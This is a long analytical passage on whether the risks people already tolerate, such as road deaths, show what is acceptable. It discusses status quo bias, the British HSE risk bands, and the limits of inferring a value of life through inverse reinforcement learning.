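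The double standard can lead to deaths. If strict rules apply only to new power stations, owners have a reason to keep old, dirty ones running. Zeckhauser and Viscusi describe a drug with large health benefits and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being as harmful as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. They think approving it may be wise, partly because its use would provide information and the regulator could later reverse the decision. They expect the Food and Drug Administration would probably refuse, because people blame it more for approving harmful drugs than for keeping good ones off the market.

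However, there are good reasons to be stricter with new things. Changing a design is usually cheaper than rebuilding a factory. A new product also lacks an old one's record, and may cause a disease that takes 20 years to appear. Zeckhauser and Viscusi add that people feel safer when they see that an agency won't gamble with their health, and this reassurance is itself a benefit.

Status quo bias is another reason. People defend things already in use, so the best chance to refuse something may be before it arrives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that governments spent far less than 1 percent of the money for public programmes on checking whether the programmes worked. Many old programmes survived that would have had little chance of passing a new cost-benefit test.

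These reasons justify caution while the evidence is limited, but they don't justify holding a product to a stricter standard once its record is as long as its older rivals'. They also don't justify treating the older products' death rates as acceptable, since many of those products never had to pass a test. If a system learned λ from which products are legal, its estimate would partly reflect when each product was invented.

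### The speed limit in reverse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a check for status quo bias. They were writing about whether it would be good to make people more intelligent, but the test works for any quantity that can go up or down. If people think it would be bad to raise the quantity and also bad to lower it, they should explain why the present value is better than the values on either side. Most possible values aren't better than those on either side of them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

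Take a rural highway system with a limit of 65 miles an hour. Many people would oppose a limit of 70 because of the extra deaths and a limit of 60 because of the lost time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that going from 60 to 65 saves time worth $460 million a year and costs 40 lives, while going from 65 to 70 saves another $400 million and costs another 50 lives. Then 65 is better than both alternatives only if

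$$\frac{400}{50} < \lambda < \frac{460}{40}$$

in millions of dollars per life, which means a λ between $8 million and $11.5 million. Someone with a higher λ should want to lower the limit, and someone with a lower λ should want to raise it. People who defend 65 against both changes may have a λ in this range, but they may also just be used to 65. It would be a bad sign if they had defended 55 just as firmly when that was the limit, unless cars or roads had become safer in the meantime.

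Bostrom and Ord note that their reversal test is less informative about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. This weakens the test for speed limits, which usually come in steps of five. With only half a dozen or so plausible limits, it wouldn't be much of a coincidence if the current one were the best of them.

People can also meet the challenge with a good reason, such as the burden of change or the danger of an unexpected result. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

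Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to deal with the cost of change. If several icy winters push up road deaths, a state might lower its speed limit from 65 to 60 to bring them back down. If legislators keep the limit at 60 once the winters turn mild again, journeys will be slower and deaths fewer than before the ice, just as if they had chosen 60 in ordinary weather. Anyone who would keep it at 60 therefore has a reason to support 60 today. Anyone who would go back to 65 has shown that they prefer 65 even when it isn't the current limit.

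The last step has a problem, because by then 60 is the status quo and keeping it requires no action. Something like this happened with the national limit of 55, which outlasted the oil embargo that prompted it by more than a decade. The limit may have lasted only because legislators are slow to repeal laws, but by the logic of the test, its survival is evidence that 55 would have been a good limit before the embargo too.

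A better version would ask the question twice, once about a limit of 60 that lasts until someone repeals it and once about a limit of 60 that expires unless someone renews it. If people would keep 60 in both cases, omission bias can't explain their choice, though they might still prefer 60 because it is the current limit.

### What long experience can teach

The best reply is that people may be right to trust an old arrangement even if nobody can explain why it works. A speed limit may reflect thousands of complaints and small corrections that no document records. On this view, preferring the status quo is a sensible way to use other people's experience.

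The experiments do not rule out this reply. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede that students who kept the current safety budget could have assumed that someone had picked it for good reason. The replication fits this explanation quite well. The effect was strongest for the budget, where people knew little and could suppose that the commission knew more. It was weakest for the colour of a car, which people can choose without an expert.

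If people accept a level of risk because they assume someone else has checked it, their acceptance adds no evidence that the level is right. A system that treated 200 million drivers as 200 million separate endorsements of the present death rate would be counting the same assumption repeatedly. The strength of the evidence depends on whether anyone did check the level, and whether they could have changed it if they had found it was wrong.

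Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar argument about evolution. The human heart is probably close to the best size for the body, because evolution had plenty of time to correct it and we need a working heart for the same reasons our ancestors did. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors when food was scarce, but it is harmful now that sweets are plentiful. Evolution also favours whatever helps people to reproduce, which isn't always good for them. Social trial and error has the same limits. It needs time, fairly stable conditions, and people who care about the harm enough to correct it.

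For risks, this means the same situation has to come up often, people have to be able to see the harm and its cause, and those who suffer from it need the power to change things. A speed limit on a dangerous bend in a small town can meet all three conditions. Cars crash there every winter, everybody knows why, and residents can go to the next council meeting. If the limit has stayed at 25 for 30 years, an outsider should hesitate before changing it. Lead in petrol failed the second condition for decades because parents could not see it harming their children's brains.

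National road deaths are somewhere in between. Government statisticians see tens of thousands of deaths a year, but an individual driver learns very little about the risk from experience. There is one death for every 91 million miles driven, and someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take 7,000 years to cover that distance. Drivers notice every day how long the journey takes, so they are much better placed to correct a speed limit that is too low than one that is dangerously high. Pedestrians can see the danger, but some of them, such as children who walk to school along a fast road, can't vote.

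## From accepted to acceptable

Suppose the first four steps of the argument succeed, so that Americans know the risk of driving, could have avoided it, say they are content with it, and would choose it again from a different starting point. According to step 5, the risk is therefore acceptable, and others may use the same tradeoff when they act on drivers' behalf. Bootstrapping, which sets safety standards from the risks people have lived with, also depends on this step.

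In 1740, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality slide from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how they got there. The same slide is easy to see when step 5 is written out:

1. Americans bear a yearly risk of about 1 in 9,000 of dying on the roads.
2. They have chosen to bear it for the sake of getting around.
3. So it is right to expose them to a risk of 1 in 9,000 for an equally large benefit.

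The first two lines describe Americans and the third is a claim about what is right, so someone can believe the first two and deny the third without contradiction. The third follows only with another premise, such as the premise that if people have chosen to bear a risk for a benefit, it is right for anyone to expose them to an equal risk for an equal benefit.

This premise looks false. A motorcyclist may happily accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year for the fun of riding. That doesn't entitle a neighbour to impose the same risk by storing explosives against the motorcyclist's bedroom wall, even if the neighbour sends a cheque worth as much to the motorcyclist as the fun of riding.

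A weaker and more plausible premise is that adults should be free to take risks with their own lives as long as they don't harm anyone else. This justifies letting the motorcyclist ride, but it doesn't justify choosing risks for other people, and a system that plans deliveries for a whole country does that for millions.

Gabriel applies the objection to value learning: "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices." People can be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe. Designers also have to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from. If they remove drunk drivers from the data, for example, they make a moral judgement before the algorithm learns anything.

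The Environmental Protection Agency once looked for an acceptable level of risk among the risks that Americans already face. It had interpreted a court ruling on vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, as requiring it to determine an acceptable risk for each type of source. Fischhoff reports that the agency surveyed a range of health risks and concluded that no fixed level was acceptable in all cases. It thought the answer might depend on things an observer can't learn from a death rate: whether the harm is reversible, whether people took on the risk voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them and what the alternatives are.

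### Smaller than a risk people accept

*Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) names ten mistakes that are common in public debates about risk. The most relevant here is the sheer size fallacy, the argument that people who accept one risk should accept any smaller one. A company commits it by telling neighbours that they should accept its factory because it is less dangerous than their drive to work. The neighbours would face both risks, not choose between them. Comparing the risks would be a good argument if the options were alternatives, such as two ways of generating the same electricity.

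Several other fallacies on Hansson's list are tempting for AI system designers. One is that scientists should decide whether a risk is acceptable because they know best how large it is. Another is that weighing a risk against a benefit requires putting a price on the risk, as a harm weight in dollars does. A third is that the public must be wrong whenever it disagrees with experts.

An example shows why the size of a risk isn't enough. The Health and Safety Executive points out that a dam puts people nearby at risk while people further away share the benefits. A dam above a village of 1,000 people might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of bursting and killing them all. If each villager would want $1,000 a year to put up with this, the implied harm weight, λ, is $10 million. In one version, the dam waters the villagers' fields, while in the other it supplies a distant city of 150,000 people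 and the villagers get nothing.

| | Dam for the village | Dam for the city |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death for each villager | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly benefit for each villager | $1,500 | $0 |
| Yearly benefit for each city resident | $0 | $10 |
| Total benefit minus total cost of the risk | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Result for each villager | $500 better off | $1,000 worse off |

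*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists the probability of an unwanted event and the statistically expected amount of harm among the common technical meanings of "risk". The two dams are equal in both respects. A system given only λ and the totals would have no reason to prefer either dam, but the villagers would prefer one.

The city could fix this by paying each villager $1,200 a year. That would cost each city resident $8 and leave everybody better off. But the villagers' earlier choice to live under their own dam doesn't show that they would accept the city's dam without the payment.

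Small risks can also add up. Suppose a regulator approves any new product with a yearly risk of death of one in a million, because people accept a risk more than 100 times as large on the roads. In a country of 340 million people, a product that everyone is exposed to would kill about 340 people a year. 100 such products would kill about 34,000 a year, nearly as many as die on the roads, even though each one passed the test easily.

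The same-day delivery service is a similar case. At the 2025 death rate, a ten-mile trip has about a 1 in 9 million chance of killing someone, which hardly anyone would worry about. But the service would make 91 million of these trips a year and kill about ten people. A system that checked each trip separately would not object to any of them.

A fair count of the deaths that new products add also subtracts the deaths they prevent. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a later guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more by providing light, heat and power for life-support machines. But the guide also recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total across a population.

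HSE had faced this problem with nuclear power. It reasoned that the combined risk from a family of reactors matters as well as the risk from each one, and that there must be some maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate. But it found that number difficult or impossible to specify, partly because governments approve power stations one at a time, so it settled for a limit on each plant.

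### Candidates for the missing premise

The most obvious fix is to require consent from everyone affected, but that gives each of them a veto. If all 1,000 villagers agree to the city's dam in return for $1,200 a year, few people would object to it. But a single villager could block the water supply of 150,000 people, or hold out for a million dollars. The requirement is unworkable on the roads, because neither drivers nor ambulance crews can get permission from every pedestrian along their route.

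A planner might instead ask what people would agree to. Fischhoff thinks researchers could interview some people closely enough to learn what kinds of tradeoff most people would accept if they understood them. Surgeons rely on a similar idea when they operate on an unconscious patient. But hypothetical agreement is not actual agreement. A patient who was awake can legitimately complain that the surgeon didn't ask, even if the answer would have been yes. It is also risky to let a city that wants water guess what the villagers would say.

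By Fischhoff's own standard, a technology is acceptable only if its benefits to each person outweigh its risks to that person. Many cost-benefit analyses use a weaker standard, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. By that standard, the city's dam is acceptable even if the villagers are paid nothing. Defenders of the weaker standard can say that people who lose from one project will win from another, but Fischhoff thinks the villagers would need only mild cynicism to expect to lose again.

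The main objection to Fischhoff's standard is that nearly every large project makes somebody worse off. But Fischhoff doesn't treat the standard as absolute. Supporters of a technology that fails it would have to offer better terms or show why the technology deserves an exception. This seems reasonable, but someone then has to decide which exceptions to grant, and the standard includes no criteria for that decision.

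A society can decide democratically which risks are acceptable. The Health and Safety Executive wrote that society can only decide whether to take on major risks in the way it decides other large redistributions of benefits and costs, through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. It left the final weighing of nuclear power's benefits and risks to Parliament and the public.

But a majority can vote to put a minority at risk, as the city could do to the village, and some of the people at risk may have no vote at all. HSE noted that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern Britain, and described the risk from these and from existing British reactors as "in effect one which exists and is accepted". British voters had never had a say over the French reactors. Even a regulator that carefully distinguished tolerable from acceptable could go from saying that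 a risk exists to saying that people accept it.

The last candidate is what people would want if they were informed and had time to reflect, which is the idea behind an endorsed value. This would exclude choices people made because they didn't know about asbestos or had never thought about the danger. Gabriel sees two problems with a similar standard, the preferences of people who are informed and reason well about how to achieve their aims. The first is that designers have to correct the preferences they observe, so they are no longer simply learning from data. The second is that someone can be well informed, reason perfectly and still want to harm other people. Likewise, the city's residents might study the dam for a year and sincerely endorse it.

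These standards work best in combination. Reflection is a good test of the risks people take for themselves, while consent, fairness and a vote matter more for risks they impose on others. For example, a driver's own risk on a motorway may pass every test, but the risk to a child who walks to school beside a fast road fails on actual consent and the vote, and perhaps on fairness. Road statistics can include the driver's death and the child's in the same total.

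### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Gabriel argues against aligning AI with revealed preferences because it isn't clear why they should have any authority over what a system ought to do. He considers satisfying them, at best, a weak proxy for something that matters more, such as happiness or autonomy. He does acknowledge that a system that observes what people do can respond to them quickly, use data it already has and avoid doing things that nobody wants.

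Gabriel gives three reasons for doubt. People want things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or too little concern for the future. They also have preferences, some malicious, about how others live. A system that learned from drivers who pass dangerously close to cyclists might conclude that cyclists' safety is worth very little. And people who have had few opportunities may have adapted to expect little.

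Behaviour also reveals preferences only for the choices people face, so it is a poor guide to rare events such as emergencies. A system can't learn from ordinary commuting how much danger people would accept to evacuate a city before a hurricane.

A system aligned with what is good for people, instead of what they choose, would avoid some of these problems. It wouldn't help a smoker smoke more, for example. But Gabriel points out that an act can be in people's collective interest and still be wrong, such as scapegoating an innocent person to prevent violence. A system that promoted everyone's interests would still need a principle for trading the villagers' interests against the city's.

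Smart and colleagues criticise AI researchers for often skipping this discussion. They describe an approach that rests on three assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that training AI on preference data is a sound way to make it safe. A designer could treat a λ learned from drivers as one of the drivers' values only if all three were true. Someone who believes there are several kinds of value, such as pleasure, justice and love, may also doubt that a single number can represent them.

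Smart and colleagues' finding that most papers use preferences in place of values needs some caution because of how they chose the papers. They started from four influential papers and collected others that cited them. All four are about training AI systems with human feedback, and three are about chatbots or similar language models, so the sample was likely to contain many papers about preferences. The finding is good evidence about a large and influential part of the field, but weaker evidence about alignment research in general.

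Smart and colleagues also worry that as developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge answers, people could have fewer ways to contest the values a system learns. Villagers who can object to a dam at a public hearing would find it much harder to object to a number that a model inferred from other people's journeys.

### The British bands

For decades, British safety regulators have used a system in which a risk can be tolerable without being acceptable. It divides risks into three bands. The regulators have published numbers only for some risks of death, and they treat these numbers as guidelines.

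| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Stop the activity or make it safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the limit above and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and review it periodically |
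| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep up precautions, usually with no further action |

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, says that risks in the middle band are tolerable only once they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). "Reasonably practicable" means that a company has to take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

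So two factories can pose the same risk of death, even though the risk is tolerable at only one of them. Suppose each exposes its neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year. One has taken every reasonable precaution, while the other could halve the risk by installing a cheap valve. The second factory's risk isn't tolerable until the company installs the valve, no matter how long the neighbours have lived with the risk.

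For the same reason, companies may not let risks rise towards the upper limits just because they are below them. About 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work in the year to spring 2000, roughly a twentieth of the limit for workers. HSE would not have let the death rate rise to that limit. It expects companies to follow recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever their estimates of the risk.

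Even a very small risk can require action. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the line for broadly acceptable risks. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who put tenants in danger to avoid paying for simple safety checks. The low average risk was no excuse, because the landlords kept the savings while their tenants faced the danger.

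HSE built the system by combining three approaches that it considered inadequate on their own. A limit that protects every individual can lead regulators to spend vast sums on unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits puts no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring the best available technology would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

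The UK government now complains that the nuclear industry applies the bands too cautiously. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) calls a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site "overly conservative" because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, or 130 times as much.

On its own, that comparison is the sheer size fallacy, because people can't avoid most natural radiation and they benefit from hospital scans. But the target also matches the risk at which the broadly acceptable band begins. In 1992, the Health and Safety Executive put the risk from one millisievert a year at about 1 in 20,000. If risk is proportional to dose, as the standard model assumes, 0.02 millisieverts a year carries a risk of about one in a million.

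The government's better argument is the cost of the safety upgrades. At 0.02 millisieverts a year, the same model predicts one death per century among 10,000 neighbours. Preventing that death would be worth about $142,000 a year at the U.S. Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, so an upgrade that cost many millions a year would be hard to defend. But the government goes too far when it says such upgrades can have no health benefits, because it is keeping a model in which every reduction in dose has some benefit.

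The government is also keeping the bands. It promised that an expert panel would define their terms for the nuclear industry by June 2026. At the end of September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found some key clarifications, including on definitions of risk, more than 90 days late.

### Someone has to judge

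A defender of step 5 can reply that every alternative standard also needs someone to judge whether the villagers' consent was free, what they would want after reflection, or when a cost is grossly disproportionate. For an AI system, that judge may be the company that sells it. A company's claim that well-informed Americans would accept 30 deaths a year from its same-day deliveries is hard to disprove. If the company instead has to keep its vans below the existing death rate per mile, anyone with the accident records can check whether it does.

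British regulators have used existing risks in much this way. They set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because this was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, although fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, faced more. They made the limit for the public ten times stricter, which happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. For accidents that could kill many people at once, they started from the risk at the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable once reduced.

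This is a sensible use of tolerated risk, but it is much more modest than step 5. A ceiling based on existing risks stops a judge from allowing more harm than people already live with, but it doesn't show that this much harm is right. The judge also has to choose which existing risks to compare against. In 1999–2000, British service workers had a yearly risk of death at work of about 1 in 389,000. If regulators had started from that risk instead of the risk in the most dangerous industries, the limit for workers would have been almost 400 times stricter.

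Much of the benefit also comes from publishing the number. After HSE first published its limits in 1988, Michael Barnes examined them at the public inquiry into a new nuclear station at Hinkley Point and proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large industrial plants in general, but adopted Barnes's figure as its benchmark for new nuclear stations. Barnes could challenge HSE's number because it was published, and he could also have challenged a published number that came from a panel of citizens instead of accident records.

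## What a learning system can infer from risky choices

Step 6 of the argument is that a learning system can recover the tradeoff between harm and benefit from behaviour. If it can, anyone judging which risks are acceptable would at least know λ, the weight a death has in people's own choices. The usual tool is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for goals that would explain what people do. It predicts people's journeys well, but the goals it finds may not be the ones they have.

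### From journeys to goals

To use the method, a designer lists the situations a person can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. The algorithm then starts with a possible goal, calculates how someone with that goal would behave, and adjusts the goal until the calculated behavior matches what people did as closely as possible.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review this work alongside a branch of economics in which researchers independently developed almost the same mathematics. One early system they describe learned from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in a separate set of trips. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and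 scenery, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent.

People don't always pick the best option, so most systems assume some noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always. For someone deciding whether to take a trip with benefit b and perceived probability of death q, it gives

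$$P(\text{go}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(b - \lambda q)}}$$

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 per dollar, someone takes the trip 88 percent of the time when its benefit exceeds the cost of its danger by $2, half the time when the two are equal, and 12 percent of the time when the benefit falls $2 short. If β is zero, the person takes the trip half the time, regardless of its benefit or danger.

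The noise is useful because it shows how close a decision was. Suppose an extra 1 in 10 million chance of death deters people from a trip as much as a $1.42 drop in its benefit. The system then sets λ at $14.2 million, the same as the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life.

The system can infer λ correctly even if it is wrong about β. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares human judgement with ChatGPT's, points out that the size of a reward and the amount of noise affect choices only through their ratio. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learner that assumes the wrong amount of noise multiplies the whole goal by a constant. Benefits and deaths might both look twice as important as they are, but λ, the ratio between them, stays the same.

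### A trip worth five dollars

Mistaken beliefs about the danger do change the ratio. Leaving the noise aside, a person takes a trip when

$$b > \lambda q$$

Someone who values a life at $10 million (λ) and perceives a 2 in 10 million chance of dying (q) treats the danger as a cost of $2. So does someone who values a life at $20 million and perceives a 1 in 10 million chance. Doubling λ and halving q changes no choice, so these two people will behave identically however long anyone watches them.

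Suppose a traveller takes a trip worth $5 with a true risk of death of 1.2 in 10 million, which is about the American rate in 2025 for an 11-mile drive. If the traveller knows the risk, then

$$\lambda < \frac{5}{0.00000012} \approx 42 \text{ million dollars}$$

The same kind of limit applied to a worker who stays in a dangerous job. But if the traveller perceives only a tenth of the true risk, the limit rises to about $417 million, so the traveller could be far more concerned about dying and still take the trip.

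The table also shows what happens when a system watches many such trips and finds the smallest benefit for which a person will go. In every row, the person's real λ is $14.2 million.

| Perceived risk | Limit on λ from taking a $5 trip | Smallest benefit for which the person goes | λ inferred by a system that assumes accurate perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the true risk | $4.2 million | $17.04 | $142 million |
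| The true risk | $42 million | $1.70 | $14.2 million |
| Half the true risk | $83 million | $0.85 | $7.1 million |
| A tenth of the true risk | $417 million | $0.17 | $1.4 million |

The person in the top row would turn down the $5 trip, so that row's limit applies only to someone who has a lower λ and takes the trip.

A system that assumes people perceive risks accurately will be overconfident in the values it infers. When people underestimate a danger, the system will always infer that they care less about death than they do. If smokers underestimated the deaths from smoking as badly as the League of Women Voters' members did, a system that assumed they knew the true figure would underestimate their λ by a factor of about 22. When people overestimate a danger, as some of the League's members probably did with nuclear power, the system will infer that they care more about death than they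 do.

More data doesn't correct for misperceived risk. If someone perceives every risk as a tenth of its actual size, a system infers a λ of $1.4 million after a thousand trips and a more precise $1.42 million after a million trips.

A λ of $1.42 million is the number to use for predicting what people will do, because people who underestimate the danger of driving today will probably underestimate it tomorrow too. But the planner of the same-day delivery service knows that about ten people a year will die. If the planner used the same λ, those deaths would count as a cost of $14 million instead of $142 million, because the drivers' mistake about how likely death is would be carried into a decision made by someone who knows the risk.

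People also differ in their attitudes to risk. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine Nate and Kate each choosing between an exciting restaurant, where they have a 50 percent chance of getting a table, and a mediocre one that will certainly have a table. Both value the exciting restaurant more than twice as much as the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance, but Kate chooses the mediocre restaurant because she is more averse to risk. A system that assumed everyone maximizes the average outcome would wrongly conclude that Kate likes the exciting restaurant less than Nate does.

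In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, no set of values fits what most people choose. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same trade, giving up an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and people refuse it in the first case and accept it in the second.

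Clatterbuck and colleagues note that when people treat small probabilities oddly, it can be hard to tell whether they have an unusual attitude to risk or have made an error. The difference matters when inferring which values someone endorses. A system that serves Kate should probably respect her caution, but it shouldn't respect a choice she made only because she misplaced a decimal point.

### Other goals that fit

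Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) named "degeneracy" as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced the method. Degeneracy means that many different goals can make the same behaviour optimal. Behaviour is optimal for a goal if, in every situation, no alternative to the chosen action would lead to a better future on average. If a goal gives every situation a value of zero, all futures are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal for it.

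More plausible goals can also be indistinguishable. Two people might both turn down a trip worth $1.50. The first knows the risk and has a λ of $14.2 million, so the danger costs that person $1.70. The second doesn't mind the danger but dislikes driving enough that avoiding it is worth $1.70. They will take and refuse the same trips. If new brakes then halve the risk of dying, the danger costs the first person only 85 cents, so that person takes the trip, while the second still refuses.

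This is an example of what researchers call reward shaping. If r is one goal that explains a person's behaviour, and we ignore any preference for getting things sooner, then so is

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here s is a situation, a is an action, p gives the probability of each next situation s′, and h assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. That number is added when the person arrives in a situation and subtracted when they leave, so it doesn't change which action is best. If h is −$14.2 million for a fatal crash and zero for everything else, the formula moves the cost of the crash to the decision to drive, where it appears as a fixed $1.70. This turns the goal of the person who fears dying into that of the person who dislikes driving.

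*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this is essentially the only ambiguity left if the learner has the right model of choice and knows the probabilities that people act on. Observing people in more than one environment can remove most of it. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments are enough, and the new brakes provide such a difference. So step 6 can succeed if people know the risks they are taking.

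Rawat and Rust call this condition a strong assumption. Without it, the problem has far more unknowns than data. If a driver can be in ten situations with two options in each, ten probabilities fully describe the driver's behaviour, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in the goals and beliefs behind it.

Economists often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming a value for one option in each situation. A study of people who read serialized fiction assumed that quitting the story was worth zero. The natural equivalent for travel is to assume that staying at home is worth zero, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of accessible transport. Going out can be misleading in the same way. If someone would lose a $200 shift by staying at home, the trip is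 worth $200 to them rather than $5, and taking it shows only that λ is below about $1.7 billion.

### Values and irrationality

The cases so far assume that people act sensibly on their beliefs and attitudes to risk, even when the beliefs are wrong or the attitudes are odd. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a system can learn if it doesn't know how rational people are. The paper splits a person into a goal, R, and a planner, p, which turns goals into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including mistakes. The system sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it.

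Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any goal, there is some planner that turns that goal into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the goal and always produces the observed behaviour. A person who drives to work every day might want to get to work, stay at home or become an opera singer, and for each of these goals there is a planner that produces the drive to work.

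Normally, scientists would reject such explanations as contrived and choose the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
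- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails every time.

A program for any of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to include in some form. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it also has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of human irrationality would have to include facts like this.

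There is also a reversed version of the true explanation. Define the planner −p as one that takes a goal and does what p would do with the opposite goal. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Someone who wants the opposite of what you want, and is wrong in exactly the opposite way, behaves exactly like you because the two minus signs cancel. This reversed explanation is barely longer than the true one. In the trip example, it describes a person who wants to die on the road but is extremely bad at choosing actions that would bring that about.

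A system that acts on the wrong explanation could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the system does, there is some possible human goal for which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the maximum possible amount. The theorem assumes the system can predict behaviour perfectly, so watching for longer can't rule that goal out.

Parts of the argument are less secure than the first theorem. Which explanation is shortest depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable one. They also conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, citing evidence that people disagree about what is rational and that one person's view can change with the order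 of the questions.

A system that helps people has to act on its theory of what they want, so the choice between two theories matters even when they make exactly the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the theorem, compares this with physics, where either of two such theories would do for making predictions. The theory that I want to live and the theory that I want to die may predict the same drive to work, but a machine that controls the brakes would act very differently depending on which theory it used.

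One could object that nobody would take the reversed explanation seriously, since people work out what others want all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and think a learning system needs them too. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad.

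Researchers have tried several ways to supply what is missing. One is to build known biases, such as overweighting the near future, into the planner. This accounts for the biases the designer includes, but the designer may leave out an important one. Another is to have the system learn people's biases along with their goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that a 2019 attempt to do this ran into significant practical difficulties.

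Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour treating people as resource-rational, which means that they make good use of limited time and attention. This rules out reading someone as wanting to die but always choosing actions that keep them alive, since consistently acting against one's own goals saves no effort. But we can't use this assumption to work out how much a particular driver knows about the risk of a crash, because not finding out may be a sensible way to save effort.

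For λ, I think the absurd explanations matter less than the ordinary ones. Even if we assume that people want to live, any λ above zero is still possible. One driver might have a λ of $14.2 million and perceive a tenth of the risk, while another has a λ of $1.42 million and perceives all of it. Both are normal people, so a system can't use any general assumption about human nature to determine which one it is watching.

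### Models of choice that are slightly wrong

Every system uses a simplified model of how people choose, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort the result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a system with the wrong model still arrives at a well-defined goal, which may not be the person's. The designer cannot tell from the inferred goal alone that it is wrong.

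Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the assumed probabilities can lead a system to infer a very wrong goal. On their scale from 0 to 1, two goals at a distance of 0.5 have almost nothing in common, and no error in the probabilities is small enough to guarantee that the inferred goal is closer than that to the true one. The same is true of errors about how much people discount the future.

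For example, a goal might add $120 for every drive and subtract an extra $1 billion for a fatal crash. At a risk of 1.2 in 10 million, the two terms cancel exactly, so a system can't tell from behaviour whether they belong in the goal. If the true risk is 1.3 in 10 million, they leave a cost of $10 a trip, which is enough to reverse the decision about a trip worth $5. The theorem is about the worst case, and a sensible algorithm is unlikely to choose such a strange goal. In the simple choice between going and staying at home, a 10 percent error in the perceived risk makes λ wrong by only about 10 percent, but people's perceptions can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

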